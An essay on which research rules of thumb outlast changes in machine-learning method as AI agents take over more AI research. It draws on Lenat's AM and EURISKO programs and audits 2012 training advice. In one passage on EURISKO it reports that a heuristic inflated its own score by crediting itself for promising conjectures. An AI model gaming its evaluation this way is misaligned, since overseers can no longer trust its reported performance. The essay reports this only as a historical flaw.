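# Lasting and Perishable Research Heuristics in Automated AI Research

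## Two kinds of research know-how, and why the speed of a field matters

Research heuristics are rules of thumb that scientists use to choose experiments and judge how far to trust the results. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve by training on data, relies on them heavily. Theory seldom predicts which neural network design will work best, large training runs are expensive, and laboratories have more ideas than they have the computing power to test. Researchers therefore have to guess, and experienced ones guess better. Some of what they have learned is about method, such as the rule that an old technique deserves a fair trial before anyone declares a new one better. Some is about particular techniques that happen to work at present, and that knowledge can go out of date within a few years.

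The difference matters more now that AI systems do much of AI research. If they make the field move faster, their knowledge of current techniques may go out of date sooner. Anyone who plans to rely on such a system's judgement needs to know how much of it will stay reliable.

### Heuristics, regimes and half-lives

Most machine-learning experiments compare two ways of doing one job. The baseline is the existing method that a new one is compared with. Tuning is the search for the settings, or hyperparameters, under which a method works best, such as the learning rate, which fixes how large a correction the network makes at each training step. An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system to see what it contributes. Suppose a team adds a new kind of layer to an image classifier, also lengthens the training schedule, and beats the baseline by two percentage points. If the two-point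 gain remains after the team removes the new layer, it came from the longer schedule. These steps are routine enough that developers now build them into automated systems. One such system, The AI Scientist-v2, has separate stages for feasibility checks, tuning and ablation studies, according to *AutoRL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run training experiments.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps in certain situations but is not guaranteed to. For example, when the training error jumps about instead of falling, most practitioners would first lower the learning rate, but occasionally the cause is a corrupted batch of data.

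An object-level heuristic is a bet that a particular method, architecture, setting or trick will work well, such as "use batch normalization." Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread across the examples being processed together. The advice was sound for image classifiers in the late 2010s, but it would usually be a mistake for large language models, most of which normalize their signals without using the other examples in the batch.

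A meta-heuristic, in the sense that matters here, is a principle about how to choose and judge methods, such as "tune the baseline as hard as the new method". It mentions no architecture and no trick. (Specialists in optimisation use the same word for a family of search algorithms, simulated annealing among them, which have nothing to do with the present subject.)

A regime is a period in which the same kinds of method keep working. In the mid-2010s, for example, language modelling researchers got steady gains from recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The transformer, a 2017 architecture that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, began the next regime. Much hard-won advice about training recurrent networks stopped being useful within a few years, though it had been correct when researchers first gave it.

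The half-life of a set of heuristics is the time after which half of them no longer hold. In an invented example, a guide to training image classifiers offers forty tips in 2016 and twenty of them still hold in 2020, so the set has a half-life of four years. If a constant fraction of the remaining tips fails each year, the share that survives after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. The constant rate is an idealisation, because tips that belong to one regime may well fail together when it ends, after years in which hardly any failed.

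### Research taste

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to pick problems, design experiments and interpret results before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a researcher has enough computing time this week for one experiment, and must choose between testing a new attention mechanism on a small model and repeating last month's surprising result from different random starting values. No formula settles the choice, so the researcher relies on taste. *rTaste* (2026), which evaluates how well AI agents make such choices, uses nearly the same definition and credits it to the mathematician Richard Hamming, writing in 1986.

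Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (finding out how neural networks compute what they do), defines research taste as the intuition and good judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project. People often use the term only for choosing a problem, but Nanda's definition also covers judging which anomaly deserves a second look, when to drop a line of work, whether an experiment will be convincing or inconclusive, and which of several messy findings to put at the centre of the paper. In Nanda's account, taste is partly gut feeling, but it also includes explicit knowledge of how the things the field studies work, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to keep going through setbacks.

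Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, not innate, and that people learn each part of it as fast as they get feedback. A researcher finds out within minutes or days whether they read a plot correctly, but may take months or years to learn whether a project was worth starting, so judgement about projects develops slowest.

In a 2025 essay on experimentation, Oliver Sourbut argues that research output depends on throughput (how many experiments a group runs), modelling efficiency (how much it learns from each) and exploration quality (how well it chooses them). Sourbut divides exploration quality into general principles and domain-specific taste. The general principles, such as playfulness, open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over to some extent from one field to another. Domain-specific taste is the sense of what counts as novel or interesting in a given field and what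 kind of plan will uncover it. Sourbut holds that people master this taste only through experience in the domain, and that experts who contribute outside their own fields almost always gain some depth in the new one first. What looks like general taste may be a general aptitude for acquiring taste, since some people explore more eagerly or learn more from each result.

Sourbut's division between general principles and domain-specific taste differs from the division between meta-heuristics and object-level heuristics. Sourbut sorts by field, while the second division depends on whether a rule names a particular method. For example, "Tune the baseline as hard as the new method" is domain-specific, because it applies to fields that compare adjustable methods and is of no use to a historian. A newcomer to machine learning may well need some painful experience before taking it seriously. Yet it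 is also a meta-heuristic, and it could remain useful even if every current technique were replaced. The durable part of a researcher's taste, the meta-heuristics that should outlast changes in method, may therefore be largely domain-specific in Sourbut's sense. If so, a person can accept Sourbut's view that taste is mostly domain-specific and still expect a good deal of it to last.

### What AI researchers do in 2026

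An AI researcher, or automated researcher, is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. The simplest working version is a loop called *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent (an AI system that takes actions, here editing and running code) receives a description of a training program and a metric. It proposes a change to the code, tests it with a short training run, keeps it if the metric improves, and starts again. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on automated research into robot navigation, argues that such a loop tends to settle into small refinements of the best configuration so far, because the metric doesn't show which direction is worth pursuing or when to abandon one.

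In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on its model Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size.

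Everyday use has grown as well. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI also announced there that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

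People still make most decisions about research direction. OpenAI states that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and *rTaste* cites a risk assessment of four leading laboratories that found no evidence that any of them relies on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The eight researchers and engineers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* said that high-level planning took up relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's success, and they thought it harder to automate than coding or debugging. OpenAI's figures from two years later are consistent with this, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because plans are short whether a person or an agent writes them, and a system could settle the direction of a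 project in a paragraph.

Nobody knows how long the arrangement will last. Anthropic describes taste and judgement as an area of human advantage "for now". Researchers OpenAI interviewed in the autumn still criticised the agents' research judgement, but The Rundown AI reports that one of them had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

### Why a faster field spoils stored judgement

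Acceleration here means that the field changes more per calendar year because AI does more of the research. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team studied the company for eleven weeks. METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

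An AI researcher enters this faster field with judgement it acquired earlier. Some of this judgement is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and developers have begun to store more outside the model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, give their agents a library of lessons from past experiments. The agents consult it before deciding what to run, and add a small pilot experiment when the library contains too little useful guidance. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* sends every decision about direction to an oracle that holds one human researcher's taste. Each of these stores reflects the state of the field at the time it was filled.

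Suppose object-level heuristics expire only because new methods displace old ones. If the field goes through *a* times as much change per year, a half-life of *h* years shrinks to *h*/*a*. With a half-life of four years, about 71% of a set of tips would still hold after two years. At 1.9 times the pace, the half-life drops to about 2.1 years, and only 52% would hold after two years. The 1.9 figure is METR's, and it tracks benchmark scores rather than the turnover of methods. A company can raise those scores by pushing the same methods harder, which would leave the old tips valid. But if AI also speeds up the discovery of new methods, the tips would expire sooner. Sourbut treats taste as a kind of capital that can depreciate, and expects it to do so quickly in a field like AI.

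A meta-heuristic might escape all this. If "tune the baseline as hard as the new method" rests on something that new methods leave untouched, then it makes no difference to the rule how many of them arrive in a year. This is the attraction of building an AI researcher's judgement on such principles, and the case for doing so comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Some heuristics outlast regimes.
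2. Those heuristics carry much of the value of research taste.
3. An AI system can acquire them and apply them.
4. Acceleration does not break them.

Therefore an AI researcher's taste can resist acceleration.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without the second, the lasting rules might be true but trivial, since a researcher can tune every baseline well and still spend the year testing ideas that were never going to work. The third contains two claims, because a language model may be able to recite the advice about baselines and still neglect it when the computing budget runs short. The fourth is needed because the first covers only the record so far, from a time when people did the research at human speed, and a rule with a long record might still fail under new conditions.

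The second premise is that lasting principles supply "much" of the value of taste, and the conclusion also depends on how much that is. If they supply a fifth of the value, they can protect only a fifth. People who agree about everything else can disagree about this share. Any one of the four premises could be false while the other three hold, so each is tested separately below, beginning with what a heuristic must depend on to last.

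## Sorting heuristics by what they depend on

Lists of machine-learning advice seldom give reasons. The same guide might include both "start with a learning rate of 0.001" and "give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method", although only the second is a meta-heuristic. To tell such rules apart, a researcher can rewrite each one as "in situation S, do A, because C" and ask what would make C false, since the rule should last about as long as C stays true.

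### Writing out the reason

An example in Lenat (1983), *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, shows why the reason behind a heuristic matters. Three rules from an expert system (a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules) for cleaning up chemical spills prescribe lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out and somebody replaces "lime" with "lye" in all three, the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because lime served only to neutralise those acids and lye does that too. The rule for sulphuric acid fails because lime also formed an insoluble compound that settles out, while the compound that lye forms with sulphuric acid stays dissolved.

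Nobody could tell from the three bare rules which one would break. With the reasons attached, it is easy to see that the repair is to find something that neutralises acid and also forms a precipitate. The same would apply to the libraries of past lessons that some developers now give their AI research agents. If a lesson is stored without its reason, an agent can't check whether the reason still holds, so it has to either trust the lesson or ignore it.

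"Use batch normalization" can be rewritten to include its conditions and reasons: "When training an image classifier on large batches, normalize each layer's signals over the batch, because the batch's average and spread are close to those of the whole dataset, and normalized signals make training steadier." A reader can then see when the rule would stop applying. A team short of memory might have to use batches of two or four images, whose averages are poor estimates of the dataset's. Switching from images to text passages of different lengths would also make the averages hard to interpret.

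The sulphuric acid rule also shows that a rule with two conditions is more fragile than either condition alone. If the conditions fail independently, each at a constant rate, with half-lives *h*₁ and *h*₂, the chance that both still hold after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*₁) × 2^(−*t*/*h*₂), and the rule's own half-life is *h*₁*h*₂/(*h*₁ + *h*₂). Conditions with half-lives of 4 and 12 years give a rule with a half-life of 3. It therefore pays to write down every condition, since a long-lived reason can hide a short-lived one. (If both conditions belong to one regime, the rule lasts somewhat longer than that.)

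### Why past experience helps at all

Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, called heuristics "compiled hindsight" and asked why hindsight should help in a new situation. To answer this, Lenat imagined a function that gives how appropriate each action is in each situation. The central assumption is that this function is continuous and changes slowly, so an action that worked in one situation will probably work in similar ones, and similar actions would probably have worked too. Situations also differ in when they occur, so the same assumption explains why memory is useful. Lenat wrote that memory would be "a useless frill" in a world that changed radically and rapidly enough.

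One of Lenat's examples is the rule "to test a conjecture, draw a diagram". It works very well in plane geometry but does harm in real analysis, where people tend to draw smooth curves with properties that the conjecture doesn't assume. Checking a stock of known counterexamples works better there. Lenat pictured the rule's usefulness as a curve over kinds of task that is high in geometry, negative in analysis, and zero in fields such as philosophy, where nobody would think of drawing a diagram. Adding the condition "if the conjecture is about geometry" removes the harmful part of the curve and keeps the useful part.

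Lenat considered this theory a "useful fiction", worth acting on in a complex and half-understood world but false in detail. Lenat described fields of knowledge as granular, because a new instrument, a new technique, a newly observed phenomenon or a newly named concept can change a field abruptly and turn a heuristic from useful to harmful in one step. There was also no method for plotting the curves and no agreement on what the axes should be. The published version, *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982), added that even smooth change can be too fast, as with prices on a stock exchange, so that a heuristic expires before anyone can benefit from it. It named three requirements for heuristics to work in a field: people must be able to gather data on the results (observability), conditions must not jump (continuity), and they must not drift too quickly (stability).

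Machine learning sometimes changes abruptly, as it did with the transformer, which was a new technique in Lenat's sense. The theory also suggests that a heuristic will survive such a change if its usefulness hardly varies along the axes on which the field is moving, such as architecture, model size, hardware or data. "Draw a diagram" would always be good advice for people who only did plane geometry. Likewise, the rule about tuning baselines should stay about as useful when architectures change.

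### Three kinds of support

A rule's curve can be flat because the rule follows from the logic of comparison. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a team tries 50 randomly chosen settings of the new one and 5 of the baseline. All 55 scores come from the same distribution, so, if there are no ties, the new method has a 50/55 chance, or about 91%, of getting the best score. The team will very likely report an improvement that does not exist. With equal numbers of trials, the chance is 50%. The calculation doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks, and it applies equally to methods for growing wheat.

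However, logic shows only that unequal search can create a gap. It does not settle whether "equal" should mean equal numbers of trials or equal computing time, or whether the gap is large enough to worry about. If future methods gave the same score at every setting, the rule would still be true but researchers would have no use for it.

Other rules depend on a trend in the world. The advice to prefer methods that gain from more computing makes sense as long as computing keeps getting cheaper or more plentiful. Such rules are easy to mistake for permanent ones. For example, in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) checked the popular claim that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles every 17 years and each lives for 55, the share alive is 1 − 2^(−55/17), or about 89%. This share stays the same as long as the growth continues,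 so someone who tested the claim once a generation would have confirmed it every time. But the share would begin to fall as soon as the growth stopped.

Most tips depend on a fact about current models or hardware. For example, engineers often choose layer widths that are multiples of 8 or 64 because current chips process numbers in fixed-size blocks. Such facts can hold for a decade or change with the next product launch, and nothing in the rule indicates which. Default settings and most advice about particular architectures also depend on facts like these.

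Many rules depend partly on lasting reasons and partly on facts about current models. "Try an idea on a small model before a large one" is useful partly because it saves compute, which will always have some value. But the rule also assumes that the ranking of ideas on small models carries over to large ones, which is true of current models, with exceptions.

### How old a rule is, and whether it is fundamental

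An obvious alternative is to trust whatever has lasted. In his first chapter, written to prepare engineering students for a career of constant change, Hamming writes that technical knowledge has doubled about every 17 years since Newton's time, and that the half-life of what a student learns in a technical degree is about 15 years. His evidence for the first figure is rough (the growth of libraries and of the staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he worked), and for the second he says only that "it is claimed by many". At constant rates, these figures imply that after 34 years about 21% of a graduate's training still holds while the field has become four times as large, so what survives would cover about a twentieth of the field. Hamming himself learned about vacuum tubes shortly before helping to develop the transistors that replaced them.

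Hamming advises students to concentrate on fundamentals and to become good at learning new fields. His two tests for a fundamental are that it has lasted a long time and that the rest of the field can be derived from it by the field's standard methods.

The test of age can't distinguish heuristics that depend on logic from those that depend on a long trend, so the claim about living scientists would pass it. It also can't assess new rules, some of which may depend only on logic. Derivation is a better test, but machine learning has few derivations of the kind Hamming's engineers were used to. It does work for the principle that two conditions in a comparison should differ only in the thing being tested, because equal tuning, ablation and repeated runs all follow from that principle fairly directly. By contrast, little else follows from "use batch normalization". For rules that don't belong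 to any theory, we can instead ask what would make C false, and we can do this as soon as a rule appears.

### Measuring again and remembering the answer

A guide might recommend a learning rate of 0.001, or it might recommend that readers try several learning rates, spaced by factors of three or ten, on their own task and keep the best. The first rule records the result of somebody's past measurement, while the second is an instruction to make a new one.

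Using a stored value and using a freshly measured one both rely on Lenat's assumption that conditions change slowly, but over very different intervals. The stored value has to stay right from when someone finds it until someone uses it, which may be years. The measured value only has to stay right from the sweep to the main training run. Suppose the best setting has a half-life of two years. A value from a two-year-old guide is still right with probability 50%, and a value from last week's sweep with probability above 99%. The instruction to measure stays useful longer than any value it produces. For example, researchers published scaling laws in 2020, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, data and computing. A 2022 study repeated the measurement and gave different advice on how to divide a computing budget.

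Some stored answers last, such as the "Basic Strategy" for blackjack that Lenat mentions. It is a few rules that summarise an exhaustive analysis of optimal play, and they will stay correct as long as casinos keep the same game. In machine learning, the conditions that stored answers depend on change.

Measuring is useful only if the measurement tracks what the researcher cares about. It also costs more than using a stored answer, since a sweep over five learning rates takes five runs instead of one. Nobody can afford a full-size sweep for the largest models, so teams measure on smaller models and extrapolate, which again relies on small models behaving like large ones. The advice to measure is durable, but this cheaper version of it may be less so.

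### Nine rules, sorted

The table applies the procedure to nine common rules. Adam is a widely used optimiser, an algorithm that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Learning-rate warm-up means starting with a very small learning rate and raising it over the first part of training. The expected lives are estimates based on the reasons for each rule, and they may well need correcting once someone counts how long published advice has lasted.

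| In situation S, do A | Because C | Support | What would make C false | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an image classifier trained on large batches, use batch normalization | The batch's statistics stand in for those of the whole dataset | Current models | Small batches, text of varying length | One regime; already over for most large language models |
| With Adam, start at a learning rate of 0.001 | The value worked on earlier networks | Current models | A different model size, batch size or optimiser | Often a single project |
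| At the start of training, warm up the learning rate | Full-sized steps can destabilise a new network | Current models | A starting point or optimiser that keeps early steps stable | Several architectures |
| When choosing layer widths, use multiples of 8 or 64 | Chips process numbers in fixed blocks | Current hardware | Chips with other block sizes | A few hardware generations |
| Before a large run, test the idea on a small model | Rankings on small models mostly carry over | Current models, and economy | Ideas that help only at large scale | Needs a fresh check at each big increase in scale |
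| When choosing a line of work, prefer methods that gain from compute | Computing grows cheaper or more plentiful | Trend | Supply stalls, or extra computing stops helping | As long as the trend |
| When comparing methods, give them equal tuning budgets | Unequal search creates a gap by itself | Logic of comparison | Methods whose scores do not depend on their settings | Indefinite |
| When a package of changes wins, ablate each addition | The total gain does not show which part produced it | Logic of comparison | Parts that work only in combination, which single removals misjudge | Indefinite, with care over combinations |
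| When a result is surprising, repeat it from other random starting values | One run mixes the effect with luck | Logic of comparison | Training whose outcome does not vary between runs | Indefinite |

Warm-up is the hardest heuristic to classify. By the definition used here, it is a long-lived object-level heuristic, because it rests on an observation about how current networks behave in their first few thousand training steps. A better way of setting the initial weights could make it unnecessary. It could look like a principle of method because the rule names no architecture and practitioners have found it useful both for image classifiers trained on very large batches and for transformers.

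A rule's expected life also doesn't measure how much harm the rule does after it expires. Lenat recommends looking at how steeply a rule's usefulness falls at the edge of the domain where it applies. If the fall is steep, it is worth putting a lot of effort into checking that the rule applies, and if it is gentle, there is little need. A learning rate that is ten times too high can wreck a training run, whereas an unnecessary warm-up wastes a small fraction of one. A researcher with limited time to re-examine old rules should start with those whose usefulness falls steeply, even if others are older.

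### What a general rule gives up

The rules at the bottom of the table depend on very little, but this also limits how much they help. The AI pioneer Allen Newell wanted a theory of how a problem-solving method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). According to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Newell saw every method as an improvement on the most basic one, generate and test, in which the solver produces candidates and checks each. Generate and test applies almost anywhere but is usually too slow to be useful. To do better, the solver has to use knowledge of the particular problem, and the improved method then works only where that knowledge is true.

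Lenat used the same curves to describe the trade-off. A heuristic with more specific advice has a taller, narrower curve, with roughly the same area under it. For example, "generalize a predicate" (a predicate is a true-or-false test) might become "generalize a predicate by dropping one of its conditions". The second version is more helpful, but it applies only to predicates with several conditions joined by "and".

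A heuristic that is too general gives no guidance. Lenat called the rule "Compose two operations and study the result" explosive because there are endless pairs of operations to compose. The usable version adds conditions, including that both operations have already proved valuable and that the outputs of the first overlap heavily with the inputs of the second. Lenat had the same complaint about the mathematician George Pólya's well-known maxims for solving problems, which help readers explain a discovery afterwards but give them little help in making one.

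### AM, a program with a fixed stock of rules

Lenat's program AM (1976) directly tested how far a fixed set of fairly general heuristics can go. It began with 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists and union, and 243 heuristic rules. Each concept had about 20 slots to fill in, such as examples, generalizations and conjectures, which gave AM some 2,000 small tasks at the start. AM kept the tasks on an agenda, each with the reasons for doing it, and chose the one with the best reasons. It then collected and ran the rules attached to that task's concept and to every concept more general than it. The rules filled slots, defined new concepts and added new tasks to the agenda.

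One of AM's rules was to take an operation, pick out its extreme outputs, and define the set of inputs that lead to them. For the operation that lists a number's divisors, this means looking at numbers with very few divisors, and those with exactly two are the primes. In its longest run, which took a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It started from sets and arrived at whole numbers, arithmetic, the fundamental theorem of arithmetic (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way), and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

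Then AM's progress slowed. All its rules came from set theory. When it reached twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, it had no rules about primes, divisors or multiplication, and the nearest ones it could use were for the union of sets, a concept several levels more general. The share of useless definitions rose sharply, and AM began exploring numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and the same thing soon happened there. The old rules were still true, since a rule about operations in general also applies to multiplication, but they no longer picked out which next steps were worth taking. Lenat concluded that a new field develops slowly unless people also develop new heuristics specific to it.

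If that diagnosis is right, AM is a warning against running an AI researcher on durable principles alone. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* again says that AM was apparently limited by its failure to find new heuristics for each field, but Lenat's *EURISKO* gives a larger role to the programming language. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program, and small changes to a short Lisp program about mathematics often produce another meaningful one. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them seldom produced anything useful. On this account, even good heuristics might have failed because the definitions they worked on had become unwieldy.

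Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, found a different fault. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a discovery program can continue only if its rules can work on their own outputs. The rule that took AM from lists to numbers could not do this, and AM used it only once. The rule turned lists of equal length into identical rows of a single symbol, which Lenat then named "numbers". Applying the rule to those rows could reveal no further structure.

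Other critics doubted that anyone could settle the matter from what Lenat had published. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a general problem in AI, the large and impressive system whose theoretical content is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Two published accounts of how AM discovered the primes even stress different rules, with Haase giving the main credit to one that looks for overlaps between concepts. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success as a display of interesting behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would show what caused its successes and failures. Haase was kinder, and thought it unusual in AI that Lenat had gone back to explain the problems at all. Dietterich's point still bears on the trade-off, though. The obvious experiment is to give AM a set of number-theory heuristics,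 change nothing else, and see whether it recovers. Without that experiment, AM's results are consistent with the view that general rules become less effective in new territory, but cannot establish it.

### EURISKO, a program that revised its rules

EURISKO, AM's successor, treated heuristics as concepts, so it could apply its rules to the rules themselves. The results were terrible at first, because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", and altering a block almost always ruined it. Over several years Lenat broke the blocks into many small slots with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO's alterations then began to produce heuristics worth keeping. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of running yielded 200 interesting new concepts, 11 of which were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful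 heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little to find there, or that the program's mathematical knowledge was too rigidly organised.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. It simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules. Most human entrants in the 1981 US national tournament brought fleets of about 20 huge ships. EURISKO won with 96 smaller ones, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. The organisers then changed the rules to prevent such fleets.

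That change was a small natural experiment on how heuristics age. It made many of EURISKO's best designs and design rules illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game were still valid. One of them was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. In 1981 this had led to ships with slightly more than the minimum agility. In 1982, although the advice about armour had reversed, the same heuristic quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in a fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships, and EURISKO won again.

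The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game and one change of rules, and Lenat himself judged which heuristics remained valid. He also reviewed the program's output after about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics that seemed wrong, and credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The heuristic "go nearly to the extreme" describes a regularity in one rulebook and is not supported by logic. That regularity survived the rule change because the organisers closed particular loopholes and kept the same style of game.

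The most general heuristics in EURISKO were the so-called weak methods, such as generate and test and hill climbing (repeatedly taking whichever small step improves the result). Few of them ever produced anything useful, and their scores sank. The scores are somewhat suspect, because one early heuristic reached nearly the maximum by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared. But Lenat also judged that it was usually more efficient to find a specific heuristic for a new situation than to follow a very general one.

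Making a rule more specific does not always make it more powerful. Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe went through AM's 243 heuristics and found an equivalent set of fewer than fifty. Most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them. In Lenat's example, "smack an overhead projector if it makes a noise" adds nothing to "smack a device that is acting up". A rule that named the model and the side to hit might add something, if it reflected where that manufacturer had mounted the motor. Specific advice goes out of date sooner, so it is worth having only when it contains a fact that the general rule lacks, and many of the tips in any collection may not contain one.

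The durable rules in the table are broad, and they also give little help in finding new ideas. Lenat distinguished heuristics that suggest promising moves from heuristics that eliminate bad ones, and thought the second kind more common because people have more failures than successes to learn from. Equal tuning, ablation and repeated runs are all of the second kind. They help a researcher reject a false improvement but don't suggest what to try next. Of the nine rules, only the preference for methods that gain from computing gives much guidance on where to look for new ideas, and it depends on a trend.

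## Measuring how long research advice has lasted

The reason behind a rule suggests how long the rule should last, and researchers can check this against old advice. They have published lists of tips for training neural networks since the 1990s. A reader in 2026 can mark each tip on one of these lists as kept, changed or dropped.

### Auditing a list from 2012

Bengio's *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (2012) is a good list to audit because it is specific, 14 years old, and contains both bets on particular techniques and principles of method. The audit also needs a fixed picture of current practice. Otherwise, the auditor can always find somebody who still follows a given tip. The table takes current practice from the recipe that Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used to train language models with 1.2 and 3 billion parameters in *Most Transformer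 Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. The recipe's architecture is the standard one behind open model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Where the recipe doesn't cover a tip, the table uses general practice.

In the table, the random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Momentum averages each correction with recent ones, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. An auditor who knows that a tip survived may be tempted to call it a principle, so it is best to sort the tips by kind before marking them.

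| Advice in 2012 | Kind | Practice in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you can tune only one setting, tune the learning rate | Principle | Same | Kept |
| Space trial values by ratios, not equal steps | Principle | Same | Kept |
| If the best value is at the edge of the range, widen the range | Principle | Same | Kept |
| With more than two or three settings, sample combinations at random instead of on a grid | Principle | Random or similar sampling | Kept |
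| Judge the final model on data that played no part in tuning | Principle | Same | Kept |
| Check that the network can memorise a tiny training set | Principle | Same | Kept |
| Mostly ignore the random seed, then try 5 to 10 seeds at the end for a little extra performance | Principle | Repeat runs to measure the noise | Changed |
| Check gradients against a numerical approximation | Principle | Software derives gradients automatically | Dropped |
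| Pre-train one layer at a time on unlabelled data | Bet | All layers train together | Dropped |
| Use batches of 32 examples | Bet | About 1,000 passages per batch | Dropped |
| Start from a learning rate of 0.01 | Bet | 0.0003 | Dropped |
| Keep the learning rate constant | Bet | Warm up, then decay | Dropped |
| Leave momentum off | Bet | Momentum of 0.9 | Dropped |
| Stop when error on held-out data stops falling | Bet | Train for a fixed number of steps | Dropped |
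| If you stop early, leave out weight decay | Bet | Weight decay of 0.1 | Dropped |
| Use sigmoid, tanh or rectifier units | Bet | Gated units | Changed |
| Give units with more inputs smaller starting weights | Bet | Still a default in common software | Kept |
| Make all hidden layers the same width | Bet | Same | Kept |
| Shuffle the training examples | Bet | Same | Kept |

Researchers have kept six of the eight principles, changed one and dropped one. They have kept three of the eleven bets, changed one and dropped seven. These verdicts apply to training language models. Someone training a small image classifier may well still use batches of 32 and stop training early, and would mark fewer bets as dropped.

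Bengio presented several of the dropped values only as defaults, and wrote that it would be foolish to rely exclusively on a learning rate of 0.01. That value is out of date, but the advice to tune the learning rate still holds. The dropped principle, checking gradients numerically, made sense when researchers often derived gradients by hand, and it still helps anyone who does.

### From counts to half-lives

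If *S* of *N* rules are left after *t* years, solving the earlier survival formula, 2^(−*t*/*h*), for the half-life gives

*h* = *t* ln 2 / ln(*N*/*S*).

For example, if 6 of 20 bets are kept after 14 years, the half-life is 14 × 0.693 / ln(20/6), or about 8 years. Three of the eleven bets in the table were kept, which gives a half-life of about 7.5 years. Six of the eight principles were kept, which gives about 34 years. Counting the changed rules as kept raises these figures to about 10 and 73 years.

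With so few rules, the estimates are very rough. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 3.5 to 20 years for the bets and from about 9 to 300 years for the principles. If bets and principles were equally likely to survive, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The rules also didn't fail independently. The 0.01 learning rate, the constant schedule and the absence of momentum were all defaults for plain gradient descent, and researchers dropped them as they moved to optimisers such as Adam. The eleven bets therefore provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would.

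The formula breaks down when every rule survives, because ln(*N*/*S*) is then zero and the half-life comes out as infinite. Suppose an auditor had picked six principles in 2012 and all six still held in 2026. The auditor can instead ask how short the half-life could be before such a perfect record became surprising. The chance that all six last 14 years is 2^(−6×14/*h*). Setting this to 5% gives

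*h* = 84 ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 19 years.

The perfect record of six principles over 14 years gives a 95% lower bound of about 19 years on their half-life, which doesn't show that they are permanent. With a half-life of 19 years, about 40% of principles would fail within 14 years, and all six would still survive by chance about one time in twenty. Raising the bound to 100 years would require about 31 principles with perfect 14-year records.

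Even the 19-year figure is valid only if the six principles could fail separately. If they all follow from one idea about fair comparison, they may fail together, and six records then provide little more evidence than one. A single principle that has lasted 14 years gives a lower bound of only about 3 years. The audit alone therefore can't show that any principle is permanent. Any argument that a principle will last much longer has to rest on the reason behind it, such as its basis in the logic of comparison.

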